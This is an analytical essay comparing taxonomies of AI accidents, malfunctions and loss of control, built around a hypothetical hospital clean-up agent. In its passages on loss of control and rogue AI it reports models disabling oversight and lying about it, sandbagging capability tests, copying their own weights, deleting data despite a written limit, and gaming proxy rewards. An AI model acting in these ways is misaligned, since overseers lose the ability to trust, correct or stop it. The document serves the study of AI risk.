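Shah and colleagues' case depends on people continuing to apply safety practices. They write that risks from mistakes will be mitigated "as long as we continue to apply these to AI systems as well". But according to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), AI development often follows the "move fast and break things" approach of consumer software instead of the safety norms of aviation, pharmaceuticals and nuclear engineering.

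Shah and colleagues mention competitive pressure when discussing military use, but the reasoning applies to any business with high stakes and impatient rivals. Their summary calls for common standards to prevent a "race to the bottom on safety". They cite self-driving cars as an example of careful staged deployment, but engineers at Uber switched off emergency braking in its cars, partly because of competitive pressure.

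Shah thinks implementing safety work within the competing constraints of a frontier AI company is a bigger challenge than working out what work to do, according to podcast host Rob Wiblin's summary of a December 2025 interview with him. That remark concerns AI safety work in general, but if it holds for misalignment, which has specialist teams, there is no obvious reason it would not also hold for mistakes.

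The premise has some support, because mistakes often hurt whoever deployed the system. Knight Capital's mistake nearly destroyed the firm, which gave other trading firms a strong reason to learn from it. The incentive is weaker when the harm falls on outsiders, such as patients who miss treatment because a hospital tried to save money on file storage.

### How high the bar is

Shah and colleagues admit that the good record on human mistakes is "partly a reflection of the fact that severe harm is a very high bar", but they don't define that bar exactly. Fortune (2025) quotes the paper as saying that existential risks that permanently destroy humanity are clear examples of severe harm. Whether lesser harms count as severe "isn't a matter for Google DeepMind to decide", according to the paper, and is for society to answer.

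That is a reasonable position for a company, but it makes the conclusion about mistakes depend on a threshold that someone else has to set. If society chose the $1 billion minimum from the early version of the RAISE Act, Knight's loss would fall short, but CrowdStrike's accident would count as severe harm already caused by a software error. The insurer Parametrix estimated that the accident cost large US companies alone $5.4 billion in direct losses.

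The high threshold for severe harm also cannot, on its own, show that mistakes are less dangerous than misuse or misalignment, because the same threshold applies to all three. Shah and colleagues need their premises about defences and safety engineering to make that comparison.

*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) treats the two kinds of harm more equally. It includes a worked safety case for an AI agent at a company called RobotCorp. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough. This one requires the probability of harm without human malice to be below 1 in 20,000, with a limit of 1 in 40,000 each for mistakes and for scheming, in which the agent secretly works against its overseers. These are limits the company has to meet, not estimates of how likely each harm is, so they do not contradict Google DeepMind's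 ranking. Here too, the work on mistakes is left to others, in a separate document outside the project's scope.

### More capable systems and larger stakes

Greater capability should prevent some errors. A better model is less likely to mistake a joke for advice, and might ask about an oddly named folder before deleting it. But it may still lack information it needs. Shah and colleagues point out that doctors often share key facts in conversation, so an AI system that sees only the digital records may make a poor decision however capable it is.

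Google DeepMind also says that the potential harm from mistakes increases significantly as AI systems become more agentic. In the earlier example with independent errors, suppose a better model errs a tenth as often, and companies respond by having it take thirty times as many actions. Harmful errors would rise from one a day to three. Each error may also be more serious, because companies would trust the better model with tasks they wouldn't give a weak one, such as controlling the appointment system.

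*Agent Meltdowns* (2026) tested how helpful agents respond to ordinary errors in their environment when no attacker is involved. The agents took unsafe or harmful actions in 164 of 208 combinations of model, supporting software and type of behaviour. The study also repeats a warning that more capable models can do greater harm when they dangerously misunderstand a request. Its count shows how widespread the behaviour was across systems, not how often a given agent would do it, and does not settle whether better models will eventually stop. The results suggest that errors deserve separate study while companies are giving agents more power.

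A more capable AI does not necessarily prevent harm when the mistake is the user's. Mowshowitz notes that the Google DeepMind scheme does not clearly cover cases in which a person misjudges a complicated situation and the AI does what it was asked. He suggests widening "mistakes" to include human ones. If a hospital administrator mistakenly tells the agent that the folder is obsolete, a more capable agent may question the instruction, but one that is only better at following orders will delete the records.

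## Malfunctions in the International AI Safety Report

The International AI Safety Report groups mistakes and misalignment together as "malfunctions", whereas Google DeepMind separates them because they need different remedies. The report's category includes a chatbot that invents a court case, and would also include an AI system that nobody could ever switch off again.

The Report, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, summarises research for governments, which agreed to support it at the Bletchley Park summit on AI safety in November 2023. It does not recommend policies, but its headings probably reach more officials than any company's do, because over 30 countries and international organisations nominated advisers for the latest edition.

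Bengio's *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (2024) was an interim edition. The first full edition was Bengio's *International AI Safety Report* (2025), and the second was by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026). All three sort risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, which come from the widespread use of AI across society. The risks listed under malfunctions have changed between editions, and so has the wording of the most serious one, loss of control.

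| Edition | Risks under "malfunctions" | Meaning of "loss of control" |
|---|---|---|
| Interim, May 2024 | Product functionality issues; bias and underrepresentation; loss of control | Society can no longer meaningfully constrain some advanced AI agents, even if they are clearly causing harm |
| First full edition, January 2025 | Reliability issues; bias; loss of control | One or more AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it |
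| Second full edition, February 2026 | Reliability challenges; loss of control | One or more AI systems operate outside anyone's control, and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible |

### From overselling to agent errors

The interim edition (Bengio et al., 2024) treated ordinary malfunctions largely as a matter of people misunderstanding a product. It listed four ways a product can fail: the task is impossible for it, it is badly engineered, something goes wrong after release, or the seller overstates or misrepresents what it can do.

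The International AI Safety Report's main example is GPT-4, which scored around the top 10% of test-takers on a simulated bar exam. Some lawyers began using it at work because of that result. Its ranking fell substantially when researchers compared it only with people who had passed the exam on their first attempt. Lawyers who relied on it faced professional consequences for errors such as inaccurate citations. These problems came from both the model's errors and the impression its exam score had given.

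The 2025 edition renamed this category "reliability issues" and defined reliability as a system's ability to consistently perform its intended function. It still listed two key causes, technical limits and misconceptions about what models can do. It added that companies have an incentive to release products before anyone has tested them adequately. The main categories in the 2026 edition were all technical, and it said little about misconceptions beyond remarking that users tend to trust confident-sounding answers.

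The 2026 edition also dropped bias, and its writers give a reason. After "extensive consultation", they narrowed the scope to "emerging risks", meaning risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. They wanted to complement other work on the broader effects of AI, including that of a new scientific panel at the United Nations. Bengio and colleagues name environmental damage, privacy and copyright as other subjects that the 2025 edition covered and theirs does not. Those three had been systemic risks, so the change was not a ruling on what counts as a malfunction. (Google DeepMind's definitions would make a biased loan model misaligned.)

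The stated reason doesn't explain why the report kept reliability. The 2025 edition listed bias and reliability issues side by side among harms that were "already well established", and invented court cases are not a frontier risk. The most likely explanation is the spread of AI agents, which get far more space in the 2026 section on reliability than in the earlier ones. The 2026 section also still mentions bias, since one of its examples of a "hallucination" is inaccurate and biased medical information.

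### Reliability failures in the 2026 edition

Reliability in the 2026 edition is the extent to which an AI system functions as its developer or user intends. Bengio and colleagues give examples of five kinds of failure:

- *Hallucination*, or presenting false information as fact. One system told airline passengers about a reduced fare for the bereaved that did not exist.
- *Basic reasoning failure*, such as getting a calculation wrong.
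- *Out-of-distribution failure*, which happens when an input is unlike the training data. An image classifier may go wrong because the lighting has changed.
- *Tool use failure*, which applies to agents. One agent sent a user's private image to an outside service. Lapses of short-term working memory also come under this heading.
- *Multi-agent failure*, in which several agents get in each other's way, for example by using up a resource they were supposed to share.

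The evidence is strongest for systems that only answer questions. In one study, models gave potentially harmful answers to 19% of medical questions, although leading models can pass medical exams. Documented harms include misdiagnoses, errors in legal briefs and financial losses. Better training and access to tools make failures rarer, but no combination of methods yet makes systems reliable enough for critical work.

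The International AI Safety Report expresses more concern about agents than about chatbots, because a person can check a chatbot's answer before acting on it but may have no chance to stop an agent. According to the 2026 edition, agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. They failed more often as tasks got longer, and could not yet plan and book a trip. Most of the 67 deployed agents in a survey from December 2024 specialised in software engineering or in operating a computer. Bengio and colleagues say that there are few systematic tests of agents' reliability and no common standard for them.

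Errors can also spread from one agent to another. If a lead agent splits a literature review among several others and one of them misreads a key paper, the lead agent may build the whole review on that misreading. The International AI Safety Report adds that agents running on the same underlying model may fail in the same way at the same time. For example, if forty hospitals all use one clean-up agent, the same failure could affect all of them at once.

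The 2025 International AI Safety Report classified a very similar danger as a systemic risk, under "market concentration and single points of failure". It warned that if hospitals or banks all relied on a few AI systems, one bug could disrupt them simultaneously. The 2026 edition has no section of that name, and its section on reliability discusses correlated failures only as a problem for groups of interacting agents. Forty clean-up agents in forty hospitals never exchange messages, so a failure they share has no obvious place in the 2026 edition.

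### Loss of control in the 2026 edition

The second full edition defines loss of control in two slightly different ways. The executive summary and the glossary define it as AI systems operating outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control". The section on loss of control instead describes regaining control as "either extremely costly or impossible".

Suppose a faulty agent keeps copying itself around a national hospital network, and engineers know how to remove it, but only by turning off every hospital computer for a month. The glossary would exclude this case because there is a clear path to regaining control, but the main section would include it because that path is extremely costly.

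Both wordings cover only extreme scenarios. Some experts think these could end in human extinction, while others think AI systems will never have the capabilities to cause them or that monitoring would detect the problem in time.

The International AI Safety Report 2025 distinguishes passive from active loss of control. The loss is *passive* if people hand important decisions to AI systems and stop checking them, either because the systems are too fast or complex to oversee or because people trust them. It is *active* if a system behaves in ways that undermine control, for instance by hiding what it is doing or resisting shutdown. The system might do so because it is misaligned, or because somebody designed or instructed it to. The 2026 edition's section on loss of control covers only active loss, and passive loss is partly covered in a section on human autonomy, under systemic risks.

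Deliberate loss of control is hard to fit under "malfunctions". The 2026 report's glossary defines a malfunction as a system's failure to operate as its developer or user intended. Some AI researchers believe that humanity should cede control to superior AI systems. If such a researcher told a very capable system to ignore all later commands, and it obeyed, humans would lose control of it even though it was operating as its user intended.

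Bengio and colleagues name three conditions for active loss of control. AI systems need the capabilities to undermine control, a propensity to use them in that way, and a deployment that gives them the opportunity. The evidence on capabilities comes mostly from laboratories:

- Models that researchers told to reach a goal "at all costs" disabled simulated oversight mechanisms. When confronted, they made false statements about what they had done.
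- Models scored lower than usual on capability tests when researchers told them that high scores would lead to restrictions on their use.
- In at least one study, a model copied what researchers had presented as its own code and weights to new servers.
- Models could not reliably pass the identity checks that cloud companies require before renting out computers, which a system would need to do in order to copy itself widely.

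Models that behave like this typically fail in basic ways or get caught, and a real loss of control would require several such abilities to work together over a long period. The International AI Safety Report therefore judges that current systems lack the capabilities to pose this risk.

"Current" here means late 2025, since the edition covers evidence published before December 2025. The edition says that agents reliably fail on longer tasks, and that the length of task they can manage has doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR, a research organisation that measures this, put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days in *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026). The judgement also predates the 2026 intrusions by AI agents into outside organisations' systems. These facts don't prove the judgement wrong, but they are a reason to give its date when quoting it.

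### The accident between the two sections

Suppose the hospital's clean-up agent deletes the appointment records. An administrator notices and revokes its access ten minutes later, and the agent does not resist. This is not loss of control in any edition, because one person regained control with a few clicks.

Bengio and colleagues distinguish loss of control from current instances of AI behaving in unintended or undesirable ways, and refer readers to the reliability section for the latter. Their definition of reliability covers the deletion, since the agent did not function as the hospital intended, but the section contains very little about such cases.

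None of the International AI Safety Report's examples of reliability failures involves an agent destroying something. If the agent read the note forbidding deletion and then lost track of it, the failure was probably one of working memory. If the agent kept the note in view and deleted the folder anyway to finish the job, none of the five kinds of failure fits, because they describe systems making mistakes rather than disregarding a limit. Anthropic calls this sort of behaviour reckless and has reported it in its own models.

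The loss-of-control section covers systems that disregard limits, but only as a step towards a much worse outcome. The report therefore covers common failures with moderate harm under reliability, and an improbable failure with extreme harm under loss of control. Neither section covers an agent that destroys something important once and then stops when told to. The closest is a sentence in the reliability section, which notes that reliability may be especially important for agents in finance, energy management and scientific research.

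The report's most useful tool for analysing the deletion is in its section on loss of control, which lists three features of a deployment that affect how much harm an AI system could do: how critical the surrounding systems are, what the AI system can reach, and what it has permission to do. At the hospital, the clinics depended on the appointment records, the agent could reach the live copy, and it had permission to delete files without asking.

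### Do the two belong together?

Reliability failures and loss of control are alike mainly in that usually nobody wanted them. With agents, the line between them can also blur. If the clean-up agent tries to delete a folder and gets the message "access denied", it might stop and report the problem, try a different command, search the server for an administrator's password, or even switch off the monitoring program that keeps interrupting it. Stopping to report the problem is ordinary good behaviour, and switching off the monitoring program looks like an early sign of losing control, but it is hard to say exactly where in between the problem stops being one of reliability.

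The International AI Safety Report uses a mild error to explain how an AI system can learn the wrong goal, a form of misalignment that it describes as one route to loss of control. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin in a video game, and the coin was always in the same place. When they moved it, the agent ignored the coin and went to the old location.

Testing an agent in a closed environment, monitoring its tool use and limiting its permissions would also help, whether the agent is making a mistake or working against its overseers.

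There are good reasons to separate them, though. Fabricated citations have embarrassed lawyers, while loss of control could, in the worst case, kill everyone. Fabricated citations also have documented cases and measured error rates, whereas the evidence on loss of control comes from laboratory experiments and theoretical arguments, and experts disagree about whether it can happen at all. Many of the remedies differ too. Letting a model look up answers in a database reduces hallucinations but would do little to stop a system that conceals its actions. To address concealment, researchers are trying to examine what happens inside models or to have some AI systems oversee others.

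The most serious problem with the shared heading is that progress in AI may push reliability failures and loss of control in opposite directions. According to the 2026 edition, AI systems have generally become more reliable, and companies have deployed many more of them as a result. Loss of control requires capabilities that systems did not yet have, so the same progress brings it closer.

An agent that finds another way forward when a step fails is more reliable, but the same skill can also contribute to loss of control. The 2026 report lists achieving goals "in spite of obstacles" among the capabilities relevant to loss of control, and those obstacles can include permission checks.

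This opposition does not always hold. The 2024 edition notes that some recent, more capable systems had been easier to control, thanks to better tools for training and oversight. The 2025 edition calls the evidence mixed on whether misalignment will get harder to fix as systems improve. "Malfunctions" does little harm as a chapter title, but the possibility of opposite trends is enough to make it a poor unit of measurement, because the risk from one half could fall while the risk from the other rose in the same year.

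### Roel Dobbe's objections

*AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (Dobbe, 2025), which came out a week after the 2025 edition, criticizes how that edition treats malfunctions. Roel Dobbe, of Delft University of Technology, writes from the perspective of *system safety*, a branch of engineering that deals with accidents in software-based systems. On this view, safety is a property of the whole arrangement of software, operators, procedures and management, so it makes no sense to call a model safe on its own, though it can be reliable.

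Dobbe's first objection is that the 2025 edition confuses reliability with safety. He borrows the safety engineer Nancy Leveson's claim that reliability is not enough for safety, because accidents can happen when every component works perfectly. His example is facial recognition, which becomes more dangerous in the wrong hands as it becomes more accurate. That is a case of misuse, so it is of limited use for understanding malfunctions.

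In a better example, a hospital administrator tells the agent to delete every folder that nobody has opened for a year, and it does exactly that. The backup program, which is set to discard its copy of any folder that no longer exists, then deletes the copies. If the booking software has been reading its records in a way that doesn't count as opening their folder, those records are lost even though no component has failed.

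The other claim is that reliability is not necessary for safety. AI weather forecasts for aviation are sometimes wrong, but airlines can tolerate the errors because live measurements correct the forecasts and pilots train for sudden changes in the weather. With good backups, a hospital could likewise tolerate an agent that sometimes deletes the wrong folder.

His second objection is to the word "unintended". The 2025 edition introduces malfunctions by saying that serious risks can arise "even when users have no intention to cause harm". Dobbe asks why the users' intentions are the ones that matter. Ordinary users cannot be expected to spot a hidden flaw, but developers can foresee a known type of malfunction and should prevent it. He worries that focusing on users' intentions will shift responsibility onto people who had little power over the outcome.

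One possible reply to Dobbe on reliability is that one of his main pieces of evidence is weak. He quotes the Report's statement that no current method can reliably prevent even overtly unsafe behaviour by models, and takes it to show a focus on reliability. But "reliably" there describes the methods, so the sentence does not mean that a reliable model is a safe one. The Report's section on reliability also lists misleading advertising, poor communication and premature release as causes, none of which is a property of a model.

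Scope is another possible defence of the International AI Safety Report's focus on models. A general-purpose model may be used in a hospital, a bank and a school, and no single document can analyse every such system. It is reasonable to describe the model they share and leave the rest to people who know each setting. Dobbe would say that this concedes his point, since no one can make any claim about safety without a setting. He calls "safe general-purpose AI" an oxymoron and suggests simpler models for much safety-critical work.

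The reply is stronger on "unintended". The word separates accidents from attacks, and people can foresee a harm without intending it. A hospital that leaves a ward short of nurses can predict that more patients will fall, but it doesn't want them to. A harm that nobody intended still belongs with the accidents if somebody could have foreseen it, though that foreseeability helps to decide who is to blame.

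Dobbe is right that safety is a property of whole systems, and the 2025 edition is open to his criticism because it defines the safety of an AI system as avoiding harmful outputs. He is also right that the edition's summary mentions only users' intentions. His objection to the word "unintended" is less convincing, because developers can still be held responsible for foreseeable accidents that a taxonomy classifies as unintended.

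Dobbe was an informal reviewer of the 2026 edition. The report's glossary defines malfunctions by what the developer or user intended, and the report says that deciding who is liable for harm caused by AI agents is a challenge for policymakers. But its five kinds of reliability failure are all things that AI systems do, so they would not include the hospital's missing backup.

### Degrees of losing control

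All three editions treat loss of control as a single extreme outcome. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) instead divides it into three grades, *deviation*, *bounded loss of control* and *strict loss of control*, based on how severe an event is and how long it persists. The Playbook was published by Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, and its first author, Charlotte Stix, was also in the writing group for the Report's 2026 edition. Either misalignment or a pure malfunction, with no bad goal involved, can cause the two higher grades.

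There is a good case for measuring the severity of a loss of control separately from its persistence. Bengio et al. (2024) observe that computer viruses have long spread in a way that is almost impossible to reverse, yet the internet has not collapsed. A permanent loss of control is therefore not always catastrophic. Conversely, a trading agent that ruined a bank in five minutes and then obeyed an order to stop would cause severe harm through a very brief loss of control.

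The hospital deletion would presumably be a deviation, because the harm was local and the agent stopped as soon as the administrator revoked its access. It is even debatable whether anyone lost control. The 2026 glossary defines control as the ability to influence a system's behaviour in a desired way, including by halting it. The administrator had that ability the whole time but didn't know the agent needed to be stopped.

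A worse version might reach the middle grade. Suppose the same agent runs in forty hospitals, and a scheduling error restarts it every night from a stored copy. Staff switch it off each morning, and engineers need two weeks to find all the copies. For those two weeks nobody can shut the agent down permanently, even though it isn't trying to survive or hide.

Severity grades would make it possible to classify events like these, and researchers could use incident archives to check whether the serious ones were becoming more common. Grades would also clarify what people mean by "loss of control". California's SB 53 requires a report when a loss of control injures one person, which is far less severe than the scenarios in the International AI Safety Report.

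One difficulty with a scale is deciding whether the disobedience or the damage must persist. If the hospital had no backup, the agent was out of control for ten minutes but the records are gone forever. Another is the language. If every runaway script counted as a small loss of control, the phrase would soon mean very little, and people might assume that small errors tend to grow into large ones. The Playbook partly avoids this by calling its lowest grade a deviation.

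A grade also doesn't indicate why something happened. An agent misled by a folder name and an agent that ignored a written warning would both have caused a deviation and done the same harm over the same ten minutes.

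## Organizational accidents and rogue AI in the 2023 catastrophic-risk overview

In *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023) sorted risks into four groups by cause instead of severity. They wrote the paper at the Center for AI Safety, a US research organisation, for a general audience. They illustrated each group with real cases, many of which did not involve AI.

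| Group | Kind of cause | What goes wrong | Some of the paper's cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | Intentional | People use AI to cause large-scale harm | The 1995 attack on the Tokyo subway |
| AI race | Environmental or structural | Competition pushes companies and countries to deploy unsafe AI or hand control to it | Ford Pinto fires, the Bhopal gas leak, the Boeing 737 MAX crashes |
| Organizational risks | Accidental | Complex AI systems, and the complex organizations behind them, produce accidents | Challenger, Chernobyl, Three Mile Island, the Sverdlovsk anthrax leak |
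| Rogue AIs | Internal | People fail to control a technology more intelligent than they are | Microsoft's chatbots Tay and Bing |

Hendrycks and colleagues credit the four kinds of cause to Yampolskiy, but they define them differently. In *Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous AI*, Yampolskiy (2015) classed simple bugs, badly weighted objectives, misunderstood commands and goals misaligned with human values as "by mistake". His internal causes were changes a system makes to itself. If a designer gives an AI system a bad objective, Yampolskiy calls that a mistake, while Hendrycks and colleagues treat the result as a rogue AI. They therefore divide unintended harm between two groups, where Yampolskiy mostly had one.

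### Why accidents belong to organizations

The main example of an organizational accident is the explosion of the space shuttle Challenger about 73 seconds after liftoff in January 1986, which killed everyone on board. NASA had excellent engineers and badly wanted the launch to succeed. Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that accidents are inevitable even without malice or competition, and that much depends on how an organization prepares for them.

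They support this with *normal accident theory*, from the sociologist Charles Perrow's 1984 book *Normal Accidents*. Perrow argued that accidents are normal in complex systems because nobody can foresee every way the parts will interact. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, a maintenance tag covered the position lights for some valves, so the operators did not notice that a critical valve was closed. The tag was harmless by itself and the valve was easy to open, but together they helped keep the operators from understanding what was happening during a partial meltdown.

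Hendrycks and colleagues think AI is in a worse position than nuclear power. Engineers understand reactors well and test the components to extremes, whereas nobody fully understands how deep learning systems work, and these systems are not very reliable. They advise concentrating on stopping accidents from growing into catastrophes, not only on eliminating them.

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* uses the Swiss cheese model to explain how layers of safeguards prevent accidents. Each safeguard is a slice of cheese with holes in it, and an error causes harm only if it gets through a hole in every slice. The slices include safety culture, red teaming (having people attack a system to find its weaknesses), anomaly detection, information security and transparency. Three safeguards that each miss one error in ten would together miss one in a thousand, provided they fail independently. For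 the hospital's clean-up agent, the safeguards might be a trial run on copied files, a limit on how much the agent can delete, and a backup.

The psychologist James Reason, who developed the model, argued in *Managing the Risks of Organizational Accidents* (1997) that most effective remedies for human error change the conditions people work in, not human nature. He also thought shared practices do more than shared values to shape an organization's culture. By contrast, Hendrycks and colleagues want everyone to internalize the rules and see safety as a goal rather than a constraint. Reason's approach is easier to check, since an inspector can find out whether a hospital tests its backups but not what its staff really value.

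Perrow's pessimistic theory doesn't fit perfectly with Hendrycks and colleagues' admiration for "high reliability organizations", such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control, where staff report every mistake and study near misses. They reconcile the two by saying that catastrophes can be avoided even though accidents can't. This works for a deleted folder with a backup, but much less well for one of their other examples, a dangerous model that leaks onto the internet, because nobody can retrieve all the copies and most of the catastrophe has already happened once the model leaks.

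Organizational risks are also hard to separate from the AI race. Hendrycks and colleagues classify the 1984 Bhopal gas leak under competition because the company had cut costs by neglecting maintenance and training. Poor maintenance also contributed to the 1979 anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk, but they classify that leak under organizational risks because, they say, the state ran the site without significant competitive pressure. This claim is surprising, since the site was a Soviet military laboratory during the Cold War.

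The fictional stories by Hendrycks and colleagues also combine risks from different categories. In the story about an AI race, a military system malfunctions, detects an attack that isn't happening and retaliates, and automated systems on both sides escalate. In the story about a weak safety culture, executives overrule the chief risk officer, and terrorists later use the company's AI to steal nuclear and biological secrets. Hendrycks and colleagues classify each case by the earlier failure that made the harm possible rather than by the last event before the harm.

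### The flipped reward

Their clearest example of a real AI accident in an organization is a coding error at OpenAI. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) gives the first-hand account. Researchers were training a language model to continue a piece of text in a positive tone, using ratings from people. In simplified form, the training score had two parts:

$$\text{score} = r - \beta D$$

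Here $r$ is the reward for text that people would rate highly, $D$ measures how far the model has drifted from natural language, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty for drifting.

While reorganizing their code, the researchers introduced a bug that flipped the sign of the reward. This would usually produce gibberish, because a model with its whole score reversed gains by drifting from natural language. But the same bug also flipped the sign of the penalty, and the two reversals apparently combined to give

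$$\text{score} = -r - \beta D$$

The model now looked for the text that people would rate worst, while still writing fluently. The researchers had told raters to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, so the model soon produced nothing else, however innocent the opening. The researchers were asleep and noticed only after training had finished. (Hendrycks and colleagues describe the output as hate-filled too, which is not in the original account.)

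The researchers suggested an organizational remedy. A mechanism like Toyota's "Andon cord", which stops the production line, would have let any rater halt the training. It could have prevented the night of training that followed the bug, though not the bug itself.

The fault can also be classified differently. The finished model had learned a bad objective and pursued it very effectively. Google DeepMind's definitions would count this as misalignment, because rewarding the wrong behaviour is a flaw in training. Yampolskiy's "by mistake" group, which includes simple bugs, would also cover it. Almost four years earlier, he had imagined a reversed sign in a system that tries to maximize cancer cases instead of curing them, but he listed it under deliberate causes because he was discussing hackers.

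### Which rogue AIs seek power?

Hendrycks and colleagues define rogue AIs as systems that pursue goals against human interests. They describe four mechanisms that could lead to a loss of control: proxy gaming, goal drift, power-seeking and deception. Security lists for AI agents use "rogue" more loosely.

*Proxy gaming* is the overview's term for specification gaming, where a proxy is a measurable stand-in for what designers want. For example, OpenAI researchers trained an agent to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game in which players also score points by hitting targets. The agent found a spot where it could hit the same three targets repeatedly. It kept crashing and set its boat on fire, but it scored more than it could have by racing properly. This behavior did not require power-seeking.

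Another example, which did real harm, is healthcare software that used patients' recent medical costs to judge who might need extra care. Much less was spent on black patients than on white patients with the same needs, so the software identified fewer than half as many black patients as it should have. "Rogue" is a strange word for a program that only scores patients. It is even debatable whether the program gamed anything, because its designers had told it to use costs. Choosing that measure was a human error that a careful organization might have caught.

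In an appendix, Hendrycks and colleagues say that a serious risk does not require a power-seeking AI. Proxy gaming, goal drift, and malicious or reckless people can all cause harm without one. People can also hand over power to AI systems that never sought it, as the hospital did on a small scale when it gave the clean-up agent permission to delete files.

*Goal drift* is a change in a system's goals over time, and Hendrycks and colleagues call their discussion of it the most speculative part of the paper. Goals might drift when something useful as a means becomes an end in itself, as money does for some people. If the hospital agent kept learning from its users' feedback, it might find that they usually praise it for freeing up disk space, and begin to value empty disks for their own sake. It could then delete a great deal of data without seeking power. Goal drift leads to power-seeking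 only if the agent comes to value power or if power helps it pursue its new goal.

The argument about power-seeking draws heavily on Carlsmith's reasoning that power is useful for almost any goal. Even an agent sent to fetch coffee has a reason to avoid being switched off, because it could not then finish the task. As early evidence that agents develop such intermediate goals, the paper cites agents in a game of hide-and-seek that learned to build shelters from nearby objects without being rewarded for building. This is weak evidence for power-seeking, because building a shelter is a good way to hide, which was the agents' task.

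*Deception* can help a system gain power, but it can also occur without power-seeking. A robot arm meant to grasp a ball learned to put its hand between the ball and the camera, so that it only appeared to succeed. This could equally be called proxy gaming, with the camera image as the proxy. Deception and power-seeking are much more closely connected in a "treacherous turn", in which a system behaves well until people stop monitoring it or can no longer stop it.

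### Where a plain error goes

Harm without power-seeking can therefore be classified as an organizational risk or as rogue AI, depending on where an investigator places the cause. If the hospital scored its agent only on free disk space, the deletion was proxy gaming, which falls under rogue AI. If managers skipped the tests and kept no backup, it was an organizational accident. If the vendor rushed an untested agent to market to beat a rival, Hendrycks and colleagues would probably attribute the harm to the AI race.

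The reckless case, in which the agent reads a note forbidding deletion and deletes the folder anyway, probably fits best under proxy gaming. In discussing that risk, Hendrycks and colleagues warn that an AI system may cause harm while pursuing its goal in the most efficient way available.

A plain error at a well-run hospital is harder to classify. Suppose the staff tested the agent for months, limited its permissions and kept good backups, but the agent still deleted a folder with a misleading name. The clinics lost a morning's appointments while a technician restored the records. The agent had the right goal, and nobody was racing or neglecting safety.

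Organizational risks is the nearest group for the deletion, because Hendrycks and colleagues say that accidents happen even to the best organizations. But the deletion would go there mostly because it doesn't belong in the other three groups. Perrow's theory doesn't explain it very well, since one agent misread one name without any complicated interaction. The advice on organizational risks would also do little for the hospital, because it is mainly for AI developers. For example, Hendrycks and colleagues recommend that developers appoint a chief risk officer, protect their models from theft, and assign at least 30% of their research scientists to safety.

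Hendrycks and colleagues could reply that they never set out to classify such a case, since they present the groups as sources of *catastrophic* risk and a morning's lost appointments is not a catastrophe. A scheme for finding places to intervene doesn't need a separate group for every small error. Hendrycks and colleagues also expect the groups to interact. For instance, a race might lead a company to spend less on security, and the resulting leak might put a dangerous model in the hands of terrorists.

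This is a reasonable defence, although the paper is also concerned with small harms. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that ignoring ongoing harms could let society "drift into danger", and a plain error could start a catastrophe, as the false alarm does in their story about automated warfare. But that story also supports their approach, since the false alarm leads to war only because competition had led both sides to let machines retaliate without human approval.

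### Later versions

The Center for AI Safety's web summary, *AI Risk*, keeps the paper's four groups but describes organizational accidents differently. In the paper, putting profits before safety is a result of the AI race, and organizational accidents are most likely where safety culture is weak. According to the summary, they are most likely at organizations that "prioritize profits over safety". An accident at a company that cut corners to make money therefore fits both the AI race group and the organizational accidents group.

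Hendrycks used the same groups in a 2024 textbook chapter, *Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, 2024), but with a lower threshold for rogue AIs. The 2023 paper was about agents "far more intelligent than humans", while the chapter is about systems that "may outperform humans in many tasks", which arguably describes some systems already in use.

The paper called accidents inevitable. The textbook's summary of *Organizational Risks* still calls them hard to avoid, but says they are likely "without building a culture of safety". The well-run hospital fits the textbook's wording less well than the paper's.

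The website for the book *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics and Society* (Hendrycks, 2024) lists the sources of risk differently, as malicious use, accidents and rogue AI, along with the "role" of racing and organizational risks. This list would suit the hospital case better, because investigators could call the deletion an accident and then ask separately whether competition or bad management had contributed to it.

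## Unexpected impacts in taxonomies of societal-scale risk

A harm can also be classified by what the people who built the AI system expected of it. *TASRA: a Taxonomy and Analysis of Societal-Scale Risks from AI* (Critch and Russell, 2023) sorts risks by accountability: whose actions led to the harm, whether those people acted as one group, and whether they acted deliberately.

Taxonomies of societal-scale risk cover only harm to a whole society, which includes harm to individuals if it is widespread enough. The harm from one hospital losing its appointment records would be too small, but the same loss at several thousand hospitals would probably qualify.

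### The decision tree

Safety engineers use *fault trees* to check that they have considered every way a system can fail. They start with the failure they want to avoid and keep splitting it with tests whose outcomes cover all the possibilities. Critch and Russell start with an AI technology that has led to harm on a societal scale and ask up to five questions.

| Question | If no | If yes |
|---|---|---|
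| Is one unified group mainly accountable for creating the technology? | Type 1: Diffusion of responsibility | Next question |
| Do the creators expect a major impact on society? | Type 2: "Bigger than expected" | Next question |
| Do they expect a substantial risk to society? | Type 3: "Worse than expected" | Next question |
| Do they intend the AI to harm anyone? | Type 4: Willful indifference | Next question |
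| Are they mainly state actors? | Type 5: Criminal weaponization | Type 6: State weaponization |

Harm that nobody wanted can fall under any of the first four types, and Critch and Russell illustrate each with fiction.

Critch and Russell illustrate diffusion of responsibility with a story in which scientists release a free algorithm that uses public information to answer questions about people. Employers ask it whether job applicants are likely to be arrested in the next year. Innocent people who resemble past convicts struggle to find work, and more of them steal to get by. The police use the same algorithm and pay more attention to the unemployed, and the resulting arrests make its predictions even harsher. Critch and Russell's real example is the "flash crash" of 2010, when trading programs from many companies interacted and briefly wiped over $1 trillion off the US stock market. This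 type of risk is close to what Google DeepMind calls a structural risk.

The story for "bigger than expected" is about a chatbot that helps people with stress. It does well in a six-month test, so its makers release a free version, and over half of people in their twenties become regular users. The bot often advises them to get some distance from whatever is stressing them. The makers had not tested it on groups of friends, and when whole groups get this advice, they leave their jobs or colleges together.

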